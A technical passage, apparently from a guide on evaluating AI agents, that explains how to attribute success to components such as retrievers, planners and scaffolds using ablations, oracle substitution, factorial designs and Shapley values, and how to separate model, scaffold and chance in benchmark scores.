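Suppose the company's assistant has a retriever and a planner, and completes these shares of a set of test requests. The numbers are invented.

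| | Without the planner | With the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Without the retriever | 40% | 38% |
| With the retriever | 50% | 60% |

Together the two components add 20 points. The planner alone slightly lowers success, perhaps because its plans call for policies that the model can't look up, but it adds 10 points when the retriever is present. The planner's share of the 20 points therefore depends on the method the developer uses to divide them. There are five common methods, listed here in rough order of the compute they need for a system with k components.

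| Method | Versions of the system to run | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | k + 1 | The loss from removing each component from the full system |
| Replacement | One more for each alternative | The difference between two versions of a component |
| Oracle substitution | k + 1, plus the work of producing correct outputs | The gain from making each component perfect |
| Full factorial design | 2ᵏ | How each component's effect depends on the others |
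| Shapley values | 2ᵏ (the same runs) | A division of the total gain among the components |

### Removing one component at a time

An ablation removes one component from the full system. Removing the retriever lowers success from 60% to 38%, an effect of 22 points, and removing the planner lowers it to 50%, an effect of 10. These effects add up to 32 points, although the two components together raised success by only 20.

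Adding only the retriever to the bare system raises its score by 10 points, and adding only the planner lowers it by 2, so the system with both would score 48% if these effects simply added up. It actually scores 60%, and the extra 12 points are the interaction. Removing either component loses all 12 points, so each ablation counts them in full. Ablation can also give components too little credit. If the assistant had two retrievers that found the same passages, removing either one would change nothing, and the two ablations would make both look unnecessary.

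Ablation is the right method for deciding whether to drop one component from an otherwise unchanged system, but it is a poor way to rank components. *YouRA* (2026), which describes an agent that carries out research projects, reports removing each of four components in turn, with three language models and ten tasks. Every removal lowered the average score by more than chance could explain. But the differences between the four drops could easily be due to chance, so the experiment can't establish which component matters most.

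### Replacing a component

Developers more often want to know whether one version of a component is better than another. Suppose the assistant completes 57% of requests when a basic keyword search replaces the retriever and the planner stays. The retriever then adds 22 percentage points compared with no search, and 3 compared with keyword search. If the company already has keyword search, the 3-point gain is the relevant figure for deciding whether to buy the retriever.

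A replacement test needs few runs, but its result holds only for the two versions compared and the components around them. The result also includes the effect of everything else that changed with the component, as when a critic's trigger and response change together.

### Supplying the correct output

Oracle substitution replaces a component's output with one known to be correct. Suppose success rises from 60% to 64% when someone picks the right handbook passages by hand, and to 75% when someone writes correct plans by hand instead. The planner is then the better component to work on, even though ablating the retriever had more than twice the effect of ablating the planner. Ablation measures what a component already contributes, while oracle substitution measures how much improving it could still add. A nearly perfect component can therefore have a large ablation effect and almost no substitution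 effect.

Nushi and colleagues used this method on the image-captioning system from the teddy-bear example. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model uses those words to write 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chooses the best one. The team paid online workers to correct each component's output, fed the corrected output back into the system, and had other workers judge the final captions for 1,000 images.

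| Repaired component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the system's designers had expected to offer the most improvement. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from repairing everything, so the components interact little at this level.

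There was more interaction between the repairs to the detector's output. Correcting only the objects in its list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%. Correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%, and correcting both gave 68.0%, slightly below objects alone. The language model often couldn't build a sensible sentence from the corrected activities and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". The 0.7-point drop from correcting only the activities is just seven captions in 1,000 and could be chance, though an automatic score that compares captions with human-written ones also fell.

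The three repairs were not equally thorough, which affects how to read the table. For the reranker, workers chose the best of its top ten captions, which became the system's output. This could help only for the 80.8% of images where at least one of the ten was satisfactory. For the language model, workers only removed captions that were implausible or badly worded, and wrote no new ones. The 1.5-point gain therefore reflects better filtering. A language model that could use the corrected activities might improve the results much more, and Nushi and colleagues recommend improving it together with the detector.

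The full set of repairs and judgements cost $1,850, far less than building three better components to find out which one mattered. The method depends on people being able to read and correct what passes between components. It also requires a correct output, which is harder to supply for a planner than for a detector. Aghzal and colleagues ran this kind of test with expert plans, but a different good plan might have suited their web agent better.

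When components work in sequence, a developer can supply correct results at successively later steps. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) applies this to a language model that answers technical questions by recalling facts, reasoning to a conclusion and writing it up. In the first condition the model is given nothing, in the second it is given the relevant facts, and in the third it is given the conclusion. The gain from the first to the second shows how much the model loses by failing to recall facts, and the gain from the second to the third shows how much it loses by reasoning badly. Any errors left in the third condition come from the writing.

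### Testing every combination

A full factorial design runs every combination of components, as in the assistant's four-cell table. It is the only one of these designs that measures every interaction directly. It also uses runs efficiently, because all four versions contribute to the estimate for each component. But each additional component doubles the number of versions.

A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the possible combinations. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used one to test four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a geology simulator. The additions were a search tool that matches by meaning, a validator the agent can call, a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file, and a short memory of useful conventions. Of the 16 combinations, the team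 ran the eight with an even number of additions: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each addition is present in four of these versions and absent from the other four, and each of the other additions is present in half of each group, so comparing the groups' average results isolates the effect of that addition.

The search tool had the largest effect, lowering the average score from 0.917 to 0.880 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures similarity to a correct file. Every version with the tool scored below every version without it. The other three effects were at most 0.011 in either direction. The agent could already search the files by keyword, so this result only shows the effect of adding a second way to search. The tasks were also fairly easy. On a harder set, where the team tested only versions without the search tool, the other additions raised scores from 0.720 to between 0.768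 and 0.783.

Running half the combinations would not have revealed which two components work badly together, because this design can't distinguish an interaction between one pair from an interaction between the other pair.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, divides the total gain exactly among the components. A component's Shapley value is the average change in success when it is added, taken over every possible order of building the system from nothing, one component at a time.

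The assistant has two components and therefore two orders.

| Order | Retriever's contribution | Planner's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, then planner | +10 | +10 | 20 |
| Planner, then retriever | +22 | −2 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The contributions in each row add up to 20 because each order leads from the bare system to the full one, so the averages also add up to 20. Averaging splits the 12-point interaction equally, so the retriever gets its separate gain of 10 plus 6, and the planner gets −2 plus 6.

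For a set N of k components, let v(S) be the success rate of the system that contains only the components in S. The Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is the change when i joins S. The first is the share of the k! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three components, joining first and joining last each have a weight of 1/3, and joining after either one of the others has a weight of 1/6.

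The main argument for this formula is that it is the only one that satisfies all four of the conditions *Compositional RL* (2026) lists: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the result gets nothing, and when the scores from two tasks are added, each component's shares from those tasks are added too.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing all 2ᵏ versions of a system with k components, which means 32 versions for five components and 1,024 for ten. With 100 tasks per version, ten components would require 102,400 runs, costing nearly $190,000 at the average cost per run in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. *SkillShapley* (2026), which applies Shapley values to the steps of written instructions for agents, notes that most existing estimation methods assume much cheaper tests.

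The usual shortcut is to sample orders at random. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to work by Castro and colleagues in 2009. The developer draws an order, adds the components one at a time, records each change, and averages each component's changes over the orders drawn. Fifty orders of ten components need at most 452 versions of the system, and fifty orders of twenty need at most 952 instead of more than a million. If a component's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 10 points, the sampling error after 50 orders is about 10/√50, or 1.4 points. Chance variation in each measured success rate adds to this error.

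Guarantees that assume less are much weaker. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) gives bounds that hold for any number of samples. With a standard bound of this type, a developer who knows only that contributions lie between −100 and +100 points needs to sample 738 orders to be 95% sure of an error below 10 points.

The choice of v matters as much as the sampling. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimated Shapley values for an agent's eight tools with about 130 runs per request instead of 256. Its v is the similarity between the agent's reply with some of the tools and its reply with all of them. If the full agent is wrong, a tool gets credit for leading it to the same wrong reply. In the paper's main check, removing the highest-rated tool changed the reply far more than removing the lowest-rated one (0.67 against 0.05). That check uses the same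 similarity measure, so it doesn't test whether the tools help the agent do its job.

### All 32 versions of one agent

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) ran every combination of five components on 100 HotPotQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Liu scored each answer using F1, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer. The model scored 0.047 alone and 0.210 with all five components. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are calculated from Liu's scores for individual combinations, and the last gives the published Shapley values.

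| Component | Added first | Added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |
| Sum | +0.283 | +0.204 | +0.164 |

Only the last column adds up, within rounding, to the actual gain of 0.163. Planning lowered the score in 15 of the 16 pairs of versions that differ only in planning. An ablation would make planning look almost harmless, because removing it from the full set raises the score by just 0.003. Memory raised the score when added to the bare model but lowered it in the full agent.

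Tool use alone scored 0.284, higher than all five components together. Liu repeated this comparison with ten random seeds, and tool use alone averaged 0.233 while the full set averaged 0.177 (p = 0.023). The gap depends on the task and the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model solved 22% with tool use alone, 24% with the full set, and 43% with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. With the 70B version of Llama on HotPotQA, tool use alone and the full set scored about the same (0.369 and 0.372), and tool use with reflection reached 0.441. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and the full set 0.398.

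All five components were short blocks of text in the model's instructions. "Memory" was an instruction to keep track of facts, and "planning" was an instruction to think about strategy before each action. The agent had only four steps, so there was little to remember or plan. The results therefore apply to adding instructions, and may not carry over to a separate planner or a database of past work. The experiment used 100 tasks per benchmark, and most of the figures come from a single seed. The tool-use block also contained the command for submitting an answer, which versions without tools lacked. Liu acknowledges that part of the +0.177 therefore comes from being able to answer in the expected way.

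Liu draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. The first is that developers can assess components independently, because a formula in which each component adds a fixed amount, whatever else is present, explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. The second is that no fixed ranking of components is reliable, because Liu found sign flips, where a component hurts one version and helps another.

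The formula fits well mostly because of tool use. Whether a version has tools accounts for about 86% of the variation alone, and the fixed effects of the other four components explain only about 40% of the rest. If a developer has already decided to include tools, the formula describes the remaining versions much less well, so its overall fit is weak support for assessing the other components separately.

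The evidence for sign flips is weak too. In Liu's leading example, structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.068 when added to tool use, but raises it by 0.094 when added to tool use, planning and reflection. The second figure depends on a score of 0.254 for the version with all four components, which averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds. None of the 20 largest reversals is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

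Liu also warns against building an agent by adding whichever component helps most and stopping when no addition helps. The paper states that this procedure would have stopped at tool use alone on GSM8K. The published accuracies contradict this claim, since adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, the best result.

### Upgrading modules instead of removing them

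Many components can't be removed. An agent with no part that chooses actions, for example, does nothing. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CapaBench, a benchmark that avoids this problem by keeping every component and changing the model that runs it. The agent has modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and in the basic version Llama 3 8B runs all four. The team tested a new model in every combination of modules, from none to all four, which makes 16 versions of the agent, and computed Shapley values from the success rates. They did this for nine models. A module's Shapley value is its share of the gain from replacing the model in all four. The table gives the values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in percentage points.

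| Upgraded module | Mathematics | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | +3.8 | +7.8 |
| Reasoning | +13.1 | +45.8 |
| Action | +44.2 | +7.1 |
| Reflection | +4.2 | −0.8 |
| Total gain | 65.4 | 59.8 |

The same model contributes most as the action module on one kind of task and as the reasoning module on the other. The order of upgrades also matters here. Planning has a positive value for mathematics, but upgrading it alone lowered success on the algebra problems from 21.6% to 18.4%.

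Yang and colleagues propose using these values to choose models, and built a mixed agent for each of seven kinds of task. The mixed agents beat every single-model agent on four kinds and matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two. On mathematics, the mixed agent solved 83.8% of the problems, compared with 86.6% when Qwen2.5 filled all four modules.

The values also greatly overstate what a mix will achieve. Adding the highest value for each module to the basic agent's 18% on mathematics gives a prediction of 96%. For online shopping the same sum gives 63%, but the mix reached only 43.3%. Each value is an average over versions in which Llama 3 8B or the same test model ran the other modules, so none of those versions combined several strong models.

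One of their results does support component scores. They took 2,180 single steps from algebra problems that an agent had solved, gave each step to the models, and had another model grade the responses. Across the models, these grades correlated with the Shapley values for planning, reasoning and action at 0.81, 0.77 and 0.67, respectively. As with retrievers, though, the models differ so much in ability that these correlations are little help in choosing between two good ones.

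### Substitutes, duplicates and unlikely combinations

Removing a component requires deciding what takes its place, and that decision can change the credit given to other components. In the assistant example, "without the retriever" meant no search at all. Suppose the company uses keyword search as the baseline instead, and the assistant with keyword search completes 47% of requests without the planner and 57% with it. The planner then adds 10 points whether it is added before or after the retriever, so its Shapley value is 10 instead of 4, even though the planner itself is unchanged.

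The same difficulty arises when researchers use Shapley values to explain a model's prediction by its inputs. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the choice of baseline strongly affects the results, and a neutral baseline may not exist. Yang and colleagues tested the baseline's effect in CapaBench by changing the default model to GPT-3.5 Turbo for the robot tasks. For reasoning, 92% of the pairs of test models kept the same order, but for reflection only 58% did, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

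The values also depend on how the developer divides the system into components. If the developer adds a second retriever to the assistant that finds exactly the same passages as the first, success doesn't change. But the two retrievers now get 7 points each, and the planner's value rises from 4 to 6 because a retriever comes before it in a larger share of the possible orders.

Another objection is that the average includes systems nobody would use. Half the weight in the planner's value of 4 comes from an assistant with a planner but no retriever. If the company is certain to keep its retriever, the planner is worth 10 points. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) makes a similar criticism about model inputs, where the usual calculation combines values from different examples into cases unlike any real data. Half of Liu's 32 versions lacked tools and could hardly answer. Keeping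 tool use in every version and averaging over the other four components changes planning's value from −0.029 to −0.035 and structured reasoning's from +0.028 to +0.012.

These objections don't affect the mathematics, but they weaken the claim that Shapley values are the uniquely fair answer. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game behind the formula often doesn't match what people want to use the result for, and advises against using it except where it has a clear interpretation. It has one when a fixed gain is divided among teams that all contributed to it, but not when a developer is deciding whether to keep a planner. If a system has only a few components, its developer can publish the success rate of every combination, and readers can calculate the difference that matters for their own decision.

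### Reading a router's preferences

Some systems contain a router that learns which model or tool to send each request to. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (Armstrong, 2026) describes BOHM, a method that calculates credit from the router's learned weights, with no extra runs. The router's choices form a tree, and a component's credit is the product of the weights along the path to it. If the router gives group A a weight of 0.6, and a tool within that group a weight of 0.7, the tool's credit is 0.42. The credits of all the components add up to 1, and those within a group add up to the group's credit.

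The result describes the router's preferences. Armstrong states that it does not measure what a component contributes, and tested how far preference and contribution differ. Five language models each routed requests among five tools, which were also language models, on seven benchmarks. To compute Shapley values, Armstrong also ran each router with all 31 possible combinations of tools. On a set of programming problems, GLM-5.1 sent 69% of requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, although gpt-oss-120b did better on the same problems. BOHM ranks DeepSeek-V3.2 first (0.36 against 0.30), while the Shapley values rank gpt-oss-120b first (0.29 against 0.26).

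Across the 35 pairs of model and benchmark, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from −0.80 to 1.00. It averaged 0.22 in the nine cases where the router's top-ranked tool was also the best one, and about zero in the other 26. Routing weights are therefore a poor substitute for running the system with and without a tool. A developer who has both the weights and the results of those runs can compare them to find good tools that the router underuses.

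### What published comparisons measured

Studies that replace one component of an agent often lack the runs that any of these calculations need. Zhang and Chang extracted 94 comparisons and diagnostic results from 42 studies. In 33 of them, the researchers ran the changed agent on the whole task and measured the outcome. Fourteen of those 33 came with an interval or statistical test for the difference itself. Of these, nine favoured the new component, one favoured the old, three were inconclusive, and one showed only that the new component was not much worse.

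Assigning credit requires that the response to each decision stay the same. Zhang and Chang could confirm this in nine of the 33 cases, all from four studies, and only three of those nine came with an interval or test. Another 15 cases changed a larger package, so they can show a benefit but can't assign credit for it.

These counts don't estimate how common such evidence is in research on agents. Zhang and Chang chose the comparisons to suit their purpose instead of sampling them, and added 30 of the 94 to check claims in drafts of their own review, so their arguments influenced what they counted. A single study could supply up to seven comparisons. Coverage of topics is also uneven, and no records address when an agent should ask for help or how much computation it should use.

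## Separating the model, the scaffold and chance

Each score on an agent leaderboard comes from one model in one scaffold, working on one set of tasks in one run, and it can change when any of these changes. Leaderboards usually list agents by the name of the model, which can make the score look like a measure of the model alone. To credit a model with a higher score, a developer has to know how much of the difference came from the scaffold, the tasks and the run.

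### One model with two scores

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks, 731 of them public, from real software projects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in the leaderboard's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. That 9.5-point difference is nearly twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard scaffold. The paper argues that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability.

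The 55.4% is uncertain. Quesma (2026), which verified a different agent's score on this benchmark, lists it as self-reported. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, reports 49.75% for the same model in Claude Code and 51.80% in Auggie, a rival agent that his company sells. Moving this model out of the standard scaffold therefore seems to add 4 to 10 points. The two figures for Claude Code are 5.6 points apart, more than rerunning usually changes a score on a benchmark of this size, so the versions or settings probably differed too.

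In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) seem to show the opposite. They repaired or removed faulty tasks, leaving 642, and ran three open models in three scaffolds with one attempt per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

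They then split the variance, a measure of how widely results spread around their average, among its sources. Across all 5,778 attempts, each scored 1 or 0, the task explains 31.7% of the variance, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% combines chance with the tendency of some systems to suit some tasks. One attempt per combination is too few to separate these two, a limit that *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also notes for single-run evaluations in general.

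### What a share of variance means

A scaffold can explain 0.3% of this variance and still matter, because single attempts vary so much. Suppose two scaffolds have success rates of 45.9% and 55.4% over the same number of attempts. If each success is scored 1 and each failure 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate, or about 0.25 here. Each scaffold's average is 0.0475 from the overall average, so the 9.5-point gap that looks so large on the leaderboard contributes only 0.0475² = 0.0023, or 0.9% of the total variance.

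Splitting the variance of the nine average scores compares the effects of model and scaffold more clearly, because it leaves out the spread between individual attempts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran three models in three scaffolds, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two runs each. The shares below are calculated from the two studies' published results.

| | Dan and colleagues | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
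|---|---|---|
| Models' average scores | 88.5% to 97.1% | 57.2% to 59.0% |
| Scaffolds' average scores | 92.2% to 95.2% | 53.2% to 63.2% |
| Share due to the model | 80% | 3% |
| Share due to the scaffold | 9% | 88% |
| Share due to their interaction | 11% | 9% |

The shares are nearly reversed between the two studies, mainly because the teams chose different things to compare, so neither result is a general fact about models and scaffolds. Dan and colleagues used models of unequal ability and three finished scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models with similar scores and deliberately built scaffolds of unequal quality, ranging from a bare loop to a scaffold that compresses the context, retries failed tool calls, checks its own work and can return to an earlier state.

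Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report that in six of nine comparisons, two models swapped places when the scaffold changed. This is weak evidence that scaffolds affect the ranking. Six is the most swaps possible with three models and three scaffolds, but equally good models would average 4.5 by chance. Two of the six swaps depend on a difference of one success in 200 runs between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6.

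### Scaffold quality and room to improve

Other comparisons support the explanation based on scaffold quality. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5, or for Codex with GPT-5, over METR's default scaffolds. On the leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, which tests whether agents can reproduce results from scientific papers, the benchmark's own scaffold was a weaker baseline, and Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code.

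A scaffold also has little room to help a model that already scores high. On the 51 hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points instead of 7.5. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every scaffold.

More capable models don't reliably depend less on their scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require tools such as web search and file reading, with three attempts each. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, a larger gap than for the smaller Claude models. This excludes runs stopped by a software fault, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Part of the gap may also be due to the web tool, which was different in the simplest scaffold than in the other two.

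GPT-5.5's gaps in the same study were only 4 and 6 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of several scores cannot be negative, so a positive gap is not by itself evidence of a scaffold effect. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the expected gap would still be about 5 points.

A scaffold can handle so much of a task that changing the model doesn't change the result. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) studied a data-collection task in which the scaffold handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Seven models produced identical submissions. When the team left those decisions to the models, four had perfect scores, one scored 0.4 and two scored zero.

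### A reliability coefficient

In generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests, evaluators first decide what a score should distinguish. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) calls this the object of measurement. For someone choosing a model, the object is the model, and any advantage it gets from happening to suit one scaffold is error, but for someone choosing a finished agent, that advantage is part of what the test should measure.

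The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the objects. It runs from 0 to 1, and is roughly the correlation to expect between two evaluations of the same design with fresh tasks and scaffolds. If each model has N runs spread evenly over a scaffolds, with different tasks for each scaffold, then

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_fit / a + V_noise / N).

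V_model is the variance of the models' true averages. V_fit is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and V_noise is the variance from the choice of tasks and from chance. There is no term for a scaffold that helps every model equally, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

In an invented example, models' true averages have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so V_model is 36 squared percentage points. In the same units, V_fit is 16 and V_noise is 2,000. With one scaffold and 100 runs, the noise term is 2,000 / 100 = 20, so reliability is 36 / (36 + 16 + 20) = 0.50.

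| Runs per model | One scaffold | Four scaffolds sharing the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0.69 | 0.90 |

With one scaffold, adding tasks cannot raise reliability above 0.69, because a model's fit with that scaffold affects all its runs in the same way. The limit also depends on the spread of the models. If their standard deviation were 2 points instead of 6, V_model would be 4 and the limit would fall to 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.20, even with the same scaffolds and tasks.

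If the developer wants to rank complete systems, V_fit becomes part of the signal, and so do differences between the scaffolds' averages, say another 8. Ignoring tasks that suit one scaffold better, reliability with 400 runs is 60 / (60 + 5) = 0.92.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same contrast in nearly 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of model and scaffold combinations, but 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models. Adding any number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. For a ranking across many kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would help more, raising reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

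They also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% intervals are 0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947. As the invented example shows, agreement falls when the models are closer together, so the two benchmarks could differ in agreement even if the scaffolds did not differ.

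A benchmark can rank models reliably even when their scores are unreliable. A scaffold that adds 10 points to every model's score preserves the ranking but can lift all the models over a fixed capability threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they studied.

### Individual tasks and cost

Two scaffolds can have the same average score while solving different tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that results on individual tasks vary more between scaffolds than between models. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 scored 0.9 points higher in Pi than in mini-swe-agent, but the outcome differed on 36 tasks, with Pi doing better on 21 and mini-swe-agent on 15. Some of those differences are probably due to chance.

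Token use can differ between scaffolds even when success rates barely do. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a much larger difference in token use, about 40 times, between the scaffolds Goose and OpenCode, whose success rates were at most 8 points apart. Part of that difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. With one of the models, Goose's totals average only about 750 tokens per turn, which is very few for an agent that normally resends its instructions and history each time. OpenCode and a third scaffold, OpenHands, which log their tokens in the same format, differ by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

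### Chance between identical runs

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice with identical settings on 15 customer-service tasks. It scored 0.733 the first time and 0.867 the second, because two tasks changed from failure to success and the other 13 had the same result. In the same study, GPT-4o scored 0.667 in one scaffold and 0.400 in another. It succeeded on six tasks only in the first scaffold and on two tasks only in the second. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time.

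Larger benchmarks reduce this problem but don't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, while many published improvements are only 2 to 3 points. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

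A test with more tasks measures the difference between two systems more precisely. If each system attempts its own random set of n tasks and succeeds on a share p of them, the 95% margin of error for the difference in success rates is about 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n). If both attempt the same n tasks, it is about 1.96 × √(d/n), where d is the share of tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails. The table assumes similar systems that succeed on 70% of tasks and have different outcomes on 20%.

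| Tasks | Margin with separate tasks | Margin with the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±33 points | ±23 points |
| 100 | ±13 points | ±9 points |
| 600 | ±5.2 points | ±3.6 points |

A real difference equal to these margins would still go undetected about half the time. The formulas are also rough for 15 tasks. With that few, an exact test reaches the usual 5% level only if one system succeeds on at least six more tasks than the other, a difference of 40 points.

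Pairing helps because tasks that both systems solve, or both fail, add no noise to the difference between their scores. If the two systems' results were unrelated, they would differ on 42% of tasks and pairing would not help. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 had different outcomes in Pi and OpenCode on only 23 of 642 tasks. Comparing task by task gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points, against 2.0 for separate samples of tasks. Separate samples would need nearly twice as many tasks to be as precise.

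### Testing a change of model or scaffold

A developer can use these results to plan a comparison.

1. Rerun the unchanged system several times before testing anything new. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the spread measured on one benchmark is not a universal constant. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ on those tasks takes about 2 × (2.8 × s/δ)² runs of each version. With s = 1.5 points, this gives 9 runs for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain, the same numbers that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites from the SWE-bench Verified study.
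2. Test at least two models in at least two scaffolds, a small factorial design. Keep the tasks, time limits and grading the same, and use scaffolds good enough that someone might deploy them.
3. Give every combination the same tasks and compare results task by task. Repeated runs reduce chance variation, but they don't make up for having few tasks.
4. Report each difference with an interval. Three attempts at one question are not three independent questions, so Starace resampled whole questions, keeping all attempts and all scaffolds for a question together.
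5. Report cost per solved task, including what failed runs used, and count tokens in the same way for every scaffold.
6. Decide before the test how small a difference would be too small to matter.

Failing to detect a difference between two systems doesn't show that they are equally good. To show that, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie within a range considered negligible. If a developer treats anything under 3 points as negligible, the two scaffolds are equivalent for GLM-5.3, which scored 0.9 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in Pi (95% interval for the difference −2.8 to +0.9). Kimi K3 scored 1.6 points higher in mini-swe-agent, with an interval of −0.1 to +3.2. That interval includes zero but extends beyond 3 points, so the result shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

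In Vats and Golev's 50-task test, the interval for Goose's success rate minus OpenCode's with one model ran from −12 to +8 points. A developer who chose Goose because the test found "no significant difference" could be getting a success rate 12 points lower than with OpenCode.

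## Finding the step that made a run fail

Success rates over hundreds of runs can show that a new scaffold helps, but to fix one particular failure, a developer has to know where that run went wrong. The developer can have a language model read the log and name the step, or restore the run at some step, change that step and let the agent continue. The model's reading is often inaccurate. Rerunning gives stronger evidence, but it takes more compute and isn't always possible.

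### Decisive steps and points of no return

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant to book all her remaining parental leave. She works in Dublin, where the policy allows 90 days, and she has taken 30, so the assistant should book 60. This invented log shows what it does instead.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The planner lists the tasks: find the policy, look up the days taken, book the rest. |
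| 2 | The retriever returns the policies of the London and Dublin offices. |
| 3 | The model opens the London policy, which allows 120 days. |
| 4 | A tool call fetches the employee's record: Dublin office, 30 days taken. |
| 5 | The model calculates 120 − 30 = 90. |
| 6 | The critic, whose job is to check the policy and the arithmetic, approves the booking. |
| 7 | The scaffold books 90 days, and the assistant has no way to cancel a booking. |

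The failure appears at step 7, when the wrong number enters the personnel system, but the mistake behind it came earlier. The Who&When benchmark from 2025, a set of 184 failed runs with human labels, defines the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this definition as

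i* = min { i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 },

where τ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the run that would follow from correcting step i, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Here i* is 3, because the Dublin policy would have led to the right number. Correcting step 5, 6 or 7 would also have saved the run, but those steps come later, and steps 1 and 2 contain no mistake to correct.

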